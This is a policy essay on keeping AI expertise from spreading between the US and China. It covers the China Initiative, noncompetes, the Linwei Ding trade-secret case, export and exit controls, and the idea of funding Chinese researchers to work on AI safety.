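In 2018 the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative to stop economic espionage. Xie and colleagues report that it openly investigated about 150 academic scientists and prosecuted about two dozen of them. Most of its academic cases involved problems such as failing to disclose ties to Chinese institutions on grant applications. Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, lost his laboratory and research group after his arrest in January 2021, and prosecutors dropped all charges a year later. Times Higher Education's *Ethnic Chinese scientists fear heavy US surveillance* reports that a judge acquitted another professor, Anming Hu, after concluding that confusing rules had led to his mistakes. The department stopped using the Initiative's name in 2022.

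Many more people were afraid than were ever charged. In the summer of 2021, the Committee of 100, an organization of prominent Chinese Americans, and the University of Arizona surveyed 1,949 scientists at top American universities. The Committee of 100 published the results in *New Research Reveals Racial Profiling Among Scientists of Chinese Descent* (2021).

| | Chinese descent | Other scientists |
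|---|---|---|
| Felt racially profiled by the US government | 42.2% | 8.6% |
| Felt considerable fear or anxiety about government surveillance | 50.7% | 11.7% |
| Noncitizens who said the investigations affected their plans to stay | 42.1% | 7.1% |

About 40 percent of the scientists of Chinese descent also thought the United States should be tougher on China over stolen intellectual property. A scientist can favor enforcement and still feel that investigators are singling out people of Chinese descent.

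A few months later, Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese origin at American universities. Seventy-two percent did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. Yet 89 percent wanted to contribute to American leadership in science. Those who feared doing research were more likely to have thought about leaving, even after the analysis controlled for field, seniority and other characteristics.

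Both surveys probably overstate the problem. Xie and colleagues warn that frightened people were more likely to respond to their survey and that respondents may have exaggerated. The Committee of 100 campaigns on the issue. People who think about leaving also may not leave. Sheehan and Zhuang found a high stay rate among Chinese AI researchers over a period that includes the years of the Initiative.

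However, a later version of the Xie paper, summarized by the Stanford research center SCCEI, found that departures of China-born scientists rose by 75 percent after 2018 and that two-thirds of those who left went to China. This doesn't show that the Initiative caused the whole increase, because returns and Chinese research budgets had been climbing since before 2010, and the pandemic disrupted the later years. Given the survey evidence, suspicion probably contributed, but nobody has measured how much.

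Suspicion also harmed research by people who stayed. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* found that life scientists who had worked with Chinese colleagues published less, and with less impact, after the US National Institutes of Health began investigating such ties. Two of the 12 scientists interviewed for the study had lost their funding for several years. In Xie and colleagues' survey, 45 percent of researchers who had received federal grants wanted to avoid applying for more, most often because they feared legal trouble over a mistake on a form.

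### Why origin is a bad test

Suspecting researchers because of their origin does these harms without helping investigators find spies. Taylor and Snow estimate that fewer than one in 100,000 people with access to classified information ever commit treason. There is no good evidence that researchers of Chinese origin are more likely than others to pass on secrets. Even if they were five times as likely, at least 99,995 out of every 100,000 would be innocent.

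Many spies probably escape notice, so the true rate could be much higher. Suppose it is 0.1 percent, the rate assumed earlier for leaks, and that investigators have a far better test than origin. It flags 90 percent of the people who leak and only 10 percent of those who don't. The chance that a flagged person leaks is:

**(p × c) ÷ (p × c + (1 − p) × w)**

Here p is the share of people who leak, c is the share of leakers the test catches, and w is the share of innocent people it wrongly flags. Among 10,000 researchers, ten would leak. The test would catch nine of them and flag 999 innocent people, so more than 99 percent of those flagged would be innocent. If a tenth of the 999 then left for the rival country, it would gain about 100 experts, ten times the number of leakers.

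Herbig's figures are easy to misread in the same way. In the latest group, 17 of the 23 naturalized citizens acted at least partly out of divided loyalties, but those 17 are a tiny fraction of the roughly 20 million naturalized Americans. Over the whole period, 159 of the 209 offenders were born in the United States. Herbig also warns against attributing the rise in divided loyalties to naturalized citizens alone, because foreign ties had become more common among American-born offenders too.

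Evidence about conduct is much more useful. An employee who copies files unrelated to their job, hides a second employer or lies about a payment has done something that most colleagues haven't. Investigators can check everyone for such behavior, whatever their origin. Similar checks might have exposed Khan's copying, but they would have been less likely to catch Fuchs, whose job entitled him to see most of what he passed on.

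### Which motives can a payer influence?

Money would not have bought off Fuchs, and probably not Khan in 1975. A program that needed every expert to cooperate would therefore fail even with unlimited funds. But most people are less single-minded. Two-thirds of Herbig's latest group had several motives. A person who is both short of money and angry at an employer might stay loyal if either problem went away. Returnees also have mixed reasons, so a host country has several ways to keep them. A reliable visa, a fair investigation or the chance to lead a project may be worth more to a researcher than a bonus, and usually costs the government less.

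The United States can offer these things only to people it has already let in. It can't control how a Beijing company treats its staff or make a researcher in Hangzhou feel they belong in China. But it could avoid insulting the people it wants to pay by treating them as equals, as the Moscow center did with Russians. A program that described its recipients as dangers to contain would probably drive away the proudest of them first.

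Patriotism would make some payments easier and others nearly impossible. A researcher who returned to China partly out of attachment to the country has little reason to build models for a third party, so keeping that person there might take little or no extra money. But the same researcher would probably refuse American money to stop working for a Chinese laboratory, and colleagues and the government might see anyone who accepted it as disloyal.

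## What can laws and states do to keep knowledge in place?

Employers and governments can forbid some of what experts might do, even if they can't change what experts want. American and British companies rely mostly on contracts and lawsuits. Governments use secrecy laws and export rules, and China also uses exit controls.

| Tool | What it forbids | Whom it binds | How long | How a breach comes to light |
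|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noncompete | Working for a competitor | Employees who signed one | Often 6 to 12 months, at most 2 years in China | The new job is usually public |
| Trade secret law | Taking or using a company's secrets | Anyone who takes or knowingly receives them | As long as they stay secret | Computer logs, tips, a rival's product |
| Security clearance | Disclosing classified information | People the state gave access to | For life, unless declassified | Leaks, required reports of foreign contacts |
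| US export rules | Sharing listed technology or helping certain foreign factories without a license | Employers, US citizens and residents | As long as the rule stands | Audits, informants, companies' own reports |
| Chinese exit ban | Leaving China | Citizens named in an order | Six months to three years, or no fixed term | A check at the border |

### Paying people not to work

Some employers pay departing staff during a noncompete. In April 2025, Business Insider reported that Google DeepMind used noncompetes of six months for some of its British staff and up to a year for some senior researchers, who kept their salaries while they waited. British courts enforce noncompetes only if they protect a legitimate business interest and go no further than necessary. In 2023 the British government proposed a three-month limit, but it lost office the next year without passing one.

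A year is a long time in AI. ByteDance took about two months to work out what DeepSeek's R1 report omitted. A researcher who starts a new job after a year still has good judgment, but knows few secrets that are current.

Paid leave resembles a retention program, except that the employer pays only the people who leave. If a tenth of 1,000 researchers resigned each year, paying each of them $1 million would cost $100 million, compared with $1 billion for paying all 1,000 to stay. The employer also doesn't have to guess which ten people a buyer wants. But paid leave works only because a court can enforce the researcher's contract by ordering them not to start the new job, and an American government agency has no such contract with a researcher in Beijing.

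Chinese companies can already use noncompetes to slow the spread of know-how inside China. China's labor contract law allows noncompetes of up to two years for senior managers, senior technical staff and others with a duty of confidentiality, and the employer has to pay compensation each month. The results are uneven, since about 30 people still moved from ByteDance's model-building unit to Tencent.

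California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters, has voided almost all noncompetes since 1872. Since January 2024 its law has also barred employers from enforcing noncompetes signed in another state or country. A DeepMind researcher in London might have to wait a year to join a competitor, while a colleague in California could start the next week. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission tried to ban nearly all noncompetes nationwide, which it expected would affect about 30 million workers. A federal judge in Texas struck the rule down two weeks before it was due to take effect. The commission dropped its appeal in September 2025, so each state still sets its own policy.

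The best evidence on how noncompetes affect inventors comes from Michigan, which apparently lifted its ban on them by accident when it repealed a set of old laws in 1985. In *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment*, Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2009) used patents to trace when inventors changed employers. They found that inventors' mobility in Michigan fell by 8.1 percent relative to states that still refused to enforce noncompetes, so about 92 of every 100 inventors who would otherwise have moved still did. The effect was larger for narrow specialists and for people whose skills were most useful to their current employer, two groups that probably include many frontier AI researchers.

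In 2015, Hawaii banned noncompetes for technology workers. Balasubramanian, Chang and colleagues (2022) found in *Locked In?* that job mobility then rose by 11 percent and new hires' pay by 4 percent.

These effects are modest. In the earlier example of 1,000 experts who each have a 0.1 percent yearly chance of passing on know-how, an 8.1 percent cut in that chance would lower the risk of at least one leak from 63 to 60 percent. Although it would only delay a move, a strictly enforced year of paid leave might have a much larger effect, because the Michigan figure averages over all inventors, including many who had never signed a noncompete.

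### What happened to Linwei Ding

Trade secret law forbids taking or using information that a company has made reasonable efforts to protect. It lets people use their general skill in a new job. Under the main American statute, a judge may not stop someone from taking a job merely because of what that person knows. The law therefore protects files much better than it protects tacit knowledge.

Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, started copying files about the company's AI supercomputers in May 2022. According to prosecutors, he pasted their contents into a notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those to a personal account, which helped him avoid detection. While he was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google office to make him appear to be at work. Google became suspicious in late 2023, after he had presented his own start-up, Zhisuan, to investors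 in Beijing. Zhisuan proposed to train large AI models, and Business Today (2026) reports that its documents described copying and upgrading Google's computing platform for Chinese needs.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires an intent to benefit a foreign government. The US Department of Justice said he faced up to 10 years in prison for each count of theft and 15 for each count of espionage. But on August 20 the judge, Vince Chhabria, overturned the espionage convictions and upheld those for theft, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes Chhabria calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" and reports his finding that the evidence did not prove Ding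 had intentionally colluded with the Chinese government.

On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Ding was also fined $2,500, according to Miller (2026) in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, though Business Today reports the fine as $25,000. He is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the US government also sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

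The prison term is about as long as the paid leave DeepMind reportedly requires of some senior researchers. The verdict came 44 months after the first copying, by which time some of the stolen designs must have been out of date. The prosecution may still deter others, since few engineers would risk a trial and a criminal record for files that go out of date so quickly. Ding was already earning a Google salary when he started copying, and he wanted to run a company, so a bonus for staying might not have changed his mind.

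A case against the company that hires the employee is harder to win. In August 2025 Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, whom it accused of copying confidential files before he was due to join OpenAI. A judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI there. The next month xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that it had hired xAI staff to get xAI's secrets. In February 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed that complaint because it described what the employees had done but no misconduct by OpenAI. She allowed xAI to file a new version. Under this approach, a laboratory can lawfully hire a competitor's staff as long as it doesn't encourage them to bring secrets or use the ones they bring.

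### Secrets that belong to the state

A security clearance gives a person access to classified information in return for a lifelong duty not to disclose it. American clearance holders must also report foreign contacts and travel, but they can resign and take another job. The duty covers only classified information. Most of a frontier AI company's knowledge is commercially confidential instead, so an employee without a clearance has no such duty to the government.

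American nuclear law goes further. The Atomic Energy Act treats information about designing nuclear weapons or producing their fuel as "restricted data", no matter who discovers it. Even a bomb design that a private physicist worked out at home would be secret from the start, so lawyers call such information "born secret". It stays restricted until the government declassifies it, and anyone who discloses it intending to harm the United States can get life in prison.

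The government tested this power in 1979, when it obtained a court order stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The writer had used public sources and interviews. Six months later a newspaper printed a letter with much of the same information, and the government dropped the case.

A similar law for AI would be much harder to enforce. When Congress passed the first Atomic Energy Act in 1946, the government already controlled nearly all American work on the bomb. Private companies own today's AI methods, and Chinese laboratories already have most of them. A law could still cover a narrow set of new methods at a few companies, but those companies would have to get security clearances for their staff. That would exclude many of the foreign researchers they depend on, at least until they became citizens.

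Export rules already restrict some sharing between colleagues. They treat giving a foreign employee access to controlled technology as an export to that person's country, so the employer may need a license. Permanent residents and published research are exempt. The list of controlled technologies covers the design of advanced chips, but it has not included most general methods for training AI models. The rule therefore restricts a Chinese engineer who designs chips much more than one who trains chatbots.

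### Americans in Chinese chip factories

In October 2022 the United States applied export controls to people as well as products. The new rules required American citizens, permanent residents and anyone in the United States to get a license before helping Chinese factories develop or make advanced chips. Breaking American export law is punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

Companies reacted within days. ASML, the Dutch maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines, told its American staff to stop serving customers in China, and American equipment makers pulled engineers out of Chinese factories. The Financial Times reported that Yangtze Memory Technologies, a leading Chinese memory chip maker, had asked American employees in core technical jobs to leave. The Wall Street Journal counted at least 43 senior executives with American citizenship at 16 Chinese chip companies.

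Some of those executives valued their companies more than their citizenship. Gerald Yin, who founded the Chinese equipment maker AMEC after a career in Silicon Valley, later gave up his American citizenship and stayed at the company. The rule quickly removed engineers whose employers ordered them out, but it worked less well on founders. It also could not undo what the Americans had already taught their Chinese colleagues.

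An equivalent rule for AI would affect fewer people. The conference counts suggest that only about 60 authors of American origin worked in China in 2025. Chinese researchers who became American citizens or permanent residents before going home would add to that number, but they could make the same choice as Yin.

### What anonymous sources say about travel from China

The first reports of travel limits at a Chinese AI developer concerned DeepSeek. In March 2025 The Information, an American technology publication, reported that DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, was holding the passports of key research staff. NDTV, relaying the report, said they could not leave the country without approval. According to The Decoder, nobody had confirmed whether the order came from the company or the state, or how many of DeepSeek's roughly 130 employees it affected. The Next Web's *China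 extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* wrongly dates these events to 2026.

Bloomberg reported on May 26, 2026, that the controls had spread to private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, where people doing advanced AI work now needed official approval to travel abroad (*China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms*, Bloomberg Law, 2026). The Next Web says that employers were also asking top researchers to hand over their passports. Nusca writes that the restrictions covered founders, researchers and executives, but that it was unclear how officials chose them (*China restricts travel for top AI talent*, 2026).

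On September 28, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now also needed approval even for short trips, according to a summary by Newtalk, a Taiwanese news site. The rule was not a blanket ban, and it was unclear whether it applied to the families of all restricted experts. According to InternetUA, a Ukrainian site, Beijing planned to add people to the list over time.

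These accounts come from unnamed sources, and most of the later ones repeat Bloomberg, so they don't independently confirm one another. They are still plausible, because China has long restricted travel by senior officials and managers of state companies, and it has reportedly done the same in one AI case. In April 2026 Beijing ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company with Chinese founders and a headquarters in Singapore. Nusca reports that Beijing also barred the co-founders from leaving China. CISTEC, a Japanese center for export controls, dates the first reports of a travel ban on Manus's chief executive to March.

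### What the published rules say

China also published two relevant regulations in 2026. The reported dates for each differ because the State Council, China's cabinet, signed them before publishing them.

| | Outbound investment (Order 837) | Exit and entry (Order 841) |
|---|---|---|
| Approved or signed | Approved April 17, promulgated May 5 | Promulgated July 22 |
| Published | June 1 | July 31 |
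| In force | July 1 | September 15 |

Freshfields' *PRC’s First Overarching Outbound Investment Regulation* (2026) gives the investment regulation's approval and publication dates, and Haynes Boone's *China’s First Overarching Outbound Investment Regulation* (2026) gives its May date. The exit regulation's July dates come from Mok's *State Council, Regulations for the Control of Entry and Exit* (2026) and Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026).

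The investment regulation forbids investors to transfer prohibited technology abroad by sending technical staff, organizing overseas work, giving technical guidance across borders or training people overseas. They need a license to transfer restricted technology in these ways. The regulation defines investors as companies, other organizations and residents who acquire a stake in something abroad, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *The End of "Business Only" Overseas Expansion*. A Chinese AI company that opened a laboratory in Singapore would have to comply, but the regulation probably would not apply to a researcher who took a job in California, because taking a job is not an investment.

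A columnist quoted by Asia Times (2026) says foreign companies used to get around China's export controls by offering engineers higher pay, residency and shares to build identical factories in Vietnam, India or Mexico. The columnist thinks the new exit regulation closes that gap.

China's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (Sinocism, 2026) lets the commerce ministry and other central agencies stop citizens from leaving if they have broken technology export rules in a way that "may endanger" industrial or technological security. This ban has no fixed term. A separate ban of six months to three years applies to people who return to China after illegal acts abroad that harmed national security. The authorities must explain a ban in writing and say how to challenge it, unless doing so could affect national security or a criminal investigation.

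Song and Guan (2026), in an analysis published by the Chinese law firm Han Kun, stress that the ban requires a violation, so officials may not stop people just because of their job or employer. They also say the regulation creates no general system of travel approvals. If Bloomberg's sources are right, the approvals for AI staff must therefore rest on some other authority, perhaps an unpublished one. Song and Guan still advise companies to review the case of any key employee who plans to join a foreign competitor. A cautious employer might well discourage moves that the law allows.

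Taiwan's government thinks China's new exit rules legalize border practices that previously had no legal basis, according to Reuters' *China's new tech, national security exit rules take effect* (2026). Song and Guan point out that an older law already allowed exit bans. ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) reports that China's internet regulator said the measures were aimed at people involved in illegal cross-border activity, not ordinary travelers.

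China has already tried several ways to protect knowledge in its rare-earth industry, whose experts foreign companies were recruiting. Asia Times describes pilot schemes that barred some people from similar jobs abroad for three years after they left, and made the relatives of core staff apply early for foreign travel. Digital watermarks in company documents trigger an alert if a file turns up overseas. A travel ban is easy to enforce at an airport once someone's name is on the list, but knowing whom to list is harder. The Next Web doubts that officials can enforce travel limits as easily on several thousand AI researchers as on a few people at DeepSeek.

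### The costs of keeping people in

The most obvious harm is to the people on these lists. They may miss a job, a conference or a relative's funeral without having done anything wrong, and their children may be unable to study abroad. Human Rights in China objects in its newsletter (HRIC, 2026) that the ban for acts committed abroad involves no court, charges or defense. Travelers may learn that officials have banned them from leaving only after they return to China.

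Exit controls could also discourage experts from returning. Suppose they stop ten researchers a year from emigrating, while 300 others abroad are thinking of going home. If the controls deter more than ten of those 300, China ends up with fewer researchers than it would have had without the controls. Nobody has measured how many researchers the controls stop from leaving or deter from returning. According to InternetUA's summary, Bloomberg suggested that ambitious specialists may leave early in their careers, before officials consider them important. Nusca quotes Damien Ma of Carnegie China, who told a Singapore newspaper that "carrots are more important than sticks" for keeping talent.

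Noncompetes can have a similar effect on a smaller scale. According to *Regional Disadvantage?* (Marx, Singh and Fleming, 2015), after Michigan began to allow noncompetes, its inventors became more likely to move to states that didn't enforce them, and the effect was stronger for inventors with the most influential patents.

Travel limits also reduce what each country knows about the other. A researcher who can't attend a conference abroad tells foreign colleagues less, which protects some secrets, but also learns less from them. The nuclear exchanges that Hecker describes gave Americans their best view of China's weapons complex. Without such contact, each government has to guess how advanced the other is.

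The United States once used a form of exit control on the missile scientist Qian Xuesen, which delayed his departure but destroyed any wish he had to stay. *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, argues that democracies should fund research better rather than copy China's controls. For people trained at public expense, it also suggests waiting periods before some new jobs or an obligation to repay the cost of their training. Repayment would be fairer than a travel ban, but it would be a weak barrier because a foreign employer willing to pay a researcher $1 million a year could easily cover it.

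### Why Beijing doesn't need the money

Unlike Russia in 1992, China can pay its experts and has tightened control over their travel, so it has little reason to let a foreign government pay them to stay.

An exit ban raises the costs of leaving in the earlier inequality so much that hardly any outside offer could exceed them. Paying someone who already can't leave would not delay the spread of expertise any further.

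A foreign offer could still influence what an expert under an exit ban does at home. The ban doesn't stop researchers from answering a foreign government's emails, publishing a method or moving from a private company to a military laboratory in the same city. The emails and publications could spread know-how to third parties, and an expert who resents the ban may be more willing to help a foreign client. But a payment for keeping quiet would be hard to monitor from abroad and dangerous to accept in secret. Asia Times mentions a Chinese rare-earth manager who received about $510,000 and went to prison for eleven and a half years for leaking state secrets to an employee of a foreign company. An AI researcher who took American money but leaked nothing might struggle to convince a Chinese prosecutor that they were innocent.

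An open program would need Beijing's permission, just as the International Science and Technology Center needed Moscow's. If the reported travel approvals apply, China could also decide who attended each meeting abroad. It might send people who know little, or people it trusts to bring American methods home.

Chinese researchers who already live abroad are the main exception. Beijing can't stop them from staying where they are, although it could hold them if they visited their parents in China. The United States can offer them visas and jobs without asking Beijing.

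## Could rival researchers be paid to work on safety instead of capabilities?

An exit ban keeps researchers in China but doesn't determine what they work on. A foreign funder could offer them a grant, a fellowship or compute to switch from capabilities work, which makes AI systems more powerful, to safety research, which makes them more reliable or easier to control or check.

Paying rival researchers to work on safety resembles the redirection of Soviet weapons scientists. But a researcher who switches to safety still knows how to train a large model, and could share that knowledge with a third party or another Chinese company. The funder would mainly be paying for more safety research, and perhaps for less capabilities work.

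### Who works on AI safety in China

China's frontier AI safety field is small but growing quickly. Concordia AI, a safety group based in Beijing, counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on the subject in *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) and identified 11 key research groups. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) gives Concordia's later monthly counts as about 36 papers in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026. By then there were 28 key groups, 20 of them at universities, and the Shanghai AI Lab had co-authored about one paper in ten.

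Companies and state institutes also work on safety. ByteDance has a new safety department, according to an October 2026 issue of Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*. *AI Safety in China #26* reports that when the AI agent OpenClaw raised security concerns, Tsinghua University and the technology company Ant Group published a framework for securing it, and the Beijing AI Safety Institute released an auditing tool.

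China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which began work in February 2025. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a coalition of existing institutions, with its address at Tsinghua. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. It mainly represents China abroad and advises the government. In July 2025 it hosted the first session on AI safety for the full World AI Conference in Shanghai, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*.

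Several members of CnAISDA test models, but CnAISDA itself does not, so a foreign funder would have to choose among the members. Some would be awkward partners. One, for example, belongs to China's industry ministry and also offers testing services to the military industry.

The funder would also have to define safety, because a loosely worded grant could pay for censorship. Singer and colleagues note that Chinese evaluations range from testing whether a model helps people make dangerous chemicals to testing whether its answers harm China's national image.

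### What money exists

Nobody has published a figure for how much foreign money reaches Chinese safety researchers. In a ChinaTalk essay summarized by EconoTimes, Nick Corvino wrote that independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money" and few full-time jobs to apply for. Chinese donors gave about 14.6 billion yuan ($2.2 billion) to scientific research in 2023, but that figure doesn't show how much went to AI safety.

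Joint funding is easier to find among friendly countries. Britain's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, which awarded £27 million to 60 projects in eight countries in its first round. Its backers include OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and the Canadian and Australian safety institutes (Cummings, 2026, *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects*). The project received more than 800 applications from 42 countries (Griffin, 2026, *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*).

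Foreign researchers can already get Chinese funding for AI work. A fund backed by Ant Group offers scholars anywhere in the world 300,000 yuan (about $45,000) for a project on human-level AI, according to NYU Shanghai's *2026 CAAI-Ant Group Research Fund (AGI Special Program)* (2026).

Much of the existing cooperation between Chinese and Western safety researchers involves no grant. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). According to Maxwell (2026), in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks*, Ng and a colleague briefed staff at OpenAI's headquarters in October 2026, where American researchers wanted to know whether China would slow down if the United States did.

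### Which topics could rivals share?

Cooperating on some safety topics would reveal more than cooperating on others. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) assesses four areas against four risks: cooperation might advance the world's most capable AI, help a rival improve faster than the leader, expose other sensitive information, or give someone a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a flaw in shared software.

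| Area | Advances the frontier | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes secrets | Chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols, such as a shared definition of an AI incident | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification, such as checking how much compute a training run used | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations, which test what a model can or will do | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
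| Infrastructure, such as shared software and compute | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Protocols do best because they mostly record what everyone already knows. Verification also does well because the parties can agree in advance on the claims to check, and confirming a claim about a model doesn't improve the model. But inspectors in a data center might learn how its security works, and a partner might plant a weakness in the verification tools that lets it fake compliance later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing these tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws.

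Evaluations are riskier because testers need techniques that get the best possible performance out of a model. One such technique, telling a model to "think step by step," improved results on many tasks. Shared infrastructure is also risky because chips meant for safety experiments can be used to train a more powerful model.

These ratings are informed judgments, and they leave out how much good each kind of cooperation would do. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) reached a similar conclusion, describing risk management protocols and incident reporting as safer options.

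The safest topics to share may also be the least useful for drawing people away from capabilities work. Writing protocols takes few engineers, and verification needs specialists in chips and cryptography, many of whom have never trained a large model. Model builders' skills would fit evaluations much better, but sharing work on evaluations carries more risk.

### What rivals have shared before

In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, the electronic locks for nuclear weapons. American officials wanted Soviet weapons to be harder to set off by mistake, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing much about a warhead. The United States later refused to share the locks with China. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding blames this refusal partly on a lack of earlier contact between American and Chinese scientists,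 which made it hard to explain the locks without giving away too much.

Between 1994 and 2005, American and Russian weapons scientists worked together on an automated system to track Russian warheads. The Americans could warn the Russians that a design would fail without describing the one they used themselves. In 2000, scientists at Los Alamos demonstrated a device that measured a container of plutonium but displayed only a yes or no, for example on whether the material was weapons-grade. No treaty ever used the device, but it showed that a rival could check a claim without seeing the secret information behind it.

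Encryption offers an encouraging example and a warning. Cryptographers from many countries publicly tried to break the candidates for the Advanced Encryption Standard, the American standard that now protects much of the world's data, and a Belgian design won. But many cryptographers believe the US National Security Agency planted a weakness in a different international standard, which is the kind of sabotage Bucknall and colleagues worry about in verification tools.

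Scientific contact can also outlast official cooperation. According to NTI (2026), the American and Chinese governments have stopped working together on nuclear security, but experts from both countries met again in July 2026 at a center near Beijing that the two countries had opened ten years earlier.

These cases show that rivals can share safety methods without revealing weapons secrets. They offer little evidence about whether money would persuade researchers to switch fields, because the scientists involved already worked in that field.

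### When safer also means better

Reinforcement learning from human feedback shows how hard it can be to separate safety from capabilities. People compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model toward the kind they prefer. Researchers developed the method partly to make AI do what people want, but it also turned erratic text generators into chatbots that millions of people would use. A Chinese researcher with a foreign safety grant might make a similar discovery, and a more controllable model would also be more useful to an army.

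Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, accepts some of this risk. He argues that the United States should probably want even its adversaries to adopt a technique that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable.

A safety technique that also raises capability slightly seems worth funding on its own, but the capability gains compound across techniques. Suppose a program produces ten techniques, and each one cuts dangerous failures by a quarter and raises capability by 2 percent. Together they would cut failures by 94 percent and raise capability by 22 percent, which many funders would still accept. If each technique raised capability by 10 percent instead, the ten together would multiply it by about 2.6. Researchers rarely know these numbers before they start, so the funder would have to keep checking them and be willing to drop a project.

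### Who would have done the work anyway?

By Concordia AI's counts, safety research in China nearly quadrupled in about two years, though Concordia may have changed its definition of a relevant paper. China's main science foundation already supports research on "interpretable" AI, whose reasoning people can follow, according to NYU Shanghai's *2026 NSFC Major Research Plan* (2026). So many applicants for a foreign grant would probably be working on safety already.

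Those who did switch would leave a job behind, and their employer could hire someone else. Let n be the number of grants, a the share of recipients who would have worked on safety anyway, and f the share of vacated capabilities jobs that employers fill:

**extra safety researchers = n × (1 − a)**

**fewer capabilities researchers = n × (1 − a) × (1 − f)**

Suppose a funder pays 100 researchers $100,000 each to work on safety. If 60 percent of them would have done so anyway, the $10 million buys 40 extra safety researchers, at $250,000 each. If employers fill 90 percent of the capabilities jobs those 40 would have held, the program removes only four people from capabilities work, at $2.5 million each. Both percentages are guesses, but the share of jobs filled is probably high, because Chinese universities produce so many AI graduates. The program would do much more to expand safety research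 than to slow capabilities work.

Senior researchers, who are harder to replace, are also harder to attract. Ant Group's $45,000 grant is close to a year's starting pay in a top algorithm job, but only 10 to 15 percent of what an ordinary researcher earns in a year at a large Chinese AI company. Grants of that size would appeal mostly to students and academics. Some recipients might also keep building models on the side, much as Soviet weapons scientists kept their old jobs while on grants.

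Academics who switch can lose access to state projects as well as pay. Under China's 2026 state program for next-generation AI, people who withdraw from a project team are in principle barred from joining new national key projects until the original one ends, according to NYU Shanghai's *2026 National Science and Technology Major Program* (2026). A one-year foreign fellowship would be poor compensation for several years without state grants. Researchers would be easier to recruit between projects, or before they have joined one.

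### Laws on both sides

China's Overseas NGO Law would be the main obstacle for a foreign charity that wanted to pay Chinese researchers to work on safety. To run or finance activities in China, the charity must either register an office there or file each temporary activity through a Chinese partner, whose bank account receives the money. Other rules govern ordinary exchanges between universities, so a foreign university might find it easier to pay for the research than a foundation would. China also amended its Charity Law in 2023 to state that charitable work upholds the leadership of the Communist Party.

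Reporting results to a foreign funder could be risky too. In July 2026 Chinese officials discussed making it an offense under the 2015 National Security Law to leak AI model technology, according to RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026). By late October China had new export controls on AI, which Concordia AI described as "not the end of open weight". A researcher who sends a foreign funder details of a model's weaknesses would need to know whether these rules treat that as an export.

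The US Export Administration Regulations limit what an American funder can send. For organizations on the regulations' Entity List, the license requirement covers much more than the usual controlled technology. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a member of CnAISDA, has been on that list since March 2025. The list covers goods and technology, not cash, so an American foundation could in theory pay the academy's researchers but would need a license to send them advanced chips.

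Sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act can also block payments. Lawfare describes proposals to use both the list and sanctions against Chinese AI companies, which would leave fewer people Americans could lawfully fund.

The US government can also cut off safety researchers' access to the models they want to study. In June 2026 the Commerce Department blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to RANE. Under an order like that, an American laboratory could not let a Chinese grantee test its model. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 limits China's ability to pay researchers who have US federal grants, by barring them from talent programs that the law considers malign, including many of China's.

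Each of these laws allows some grants but adds paperwork and risk, so a careful university in either country may decide that a small award isn't worth the trouble.

### Why a small sum might still matter

The field's small size is the best reason to try. The average Alignment Project award was £450,000, so giving that much to each of China's 28 key groups would cost £12.6 million, or about $17 million. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that a $36 million grant supports one American safety nonprofit, Redwood Research. That is more than twice the cost of funding all 28 groups. Matching what Chinese companies pay, by contrast, could cost billions.

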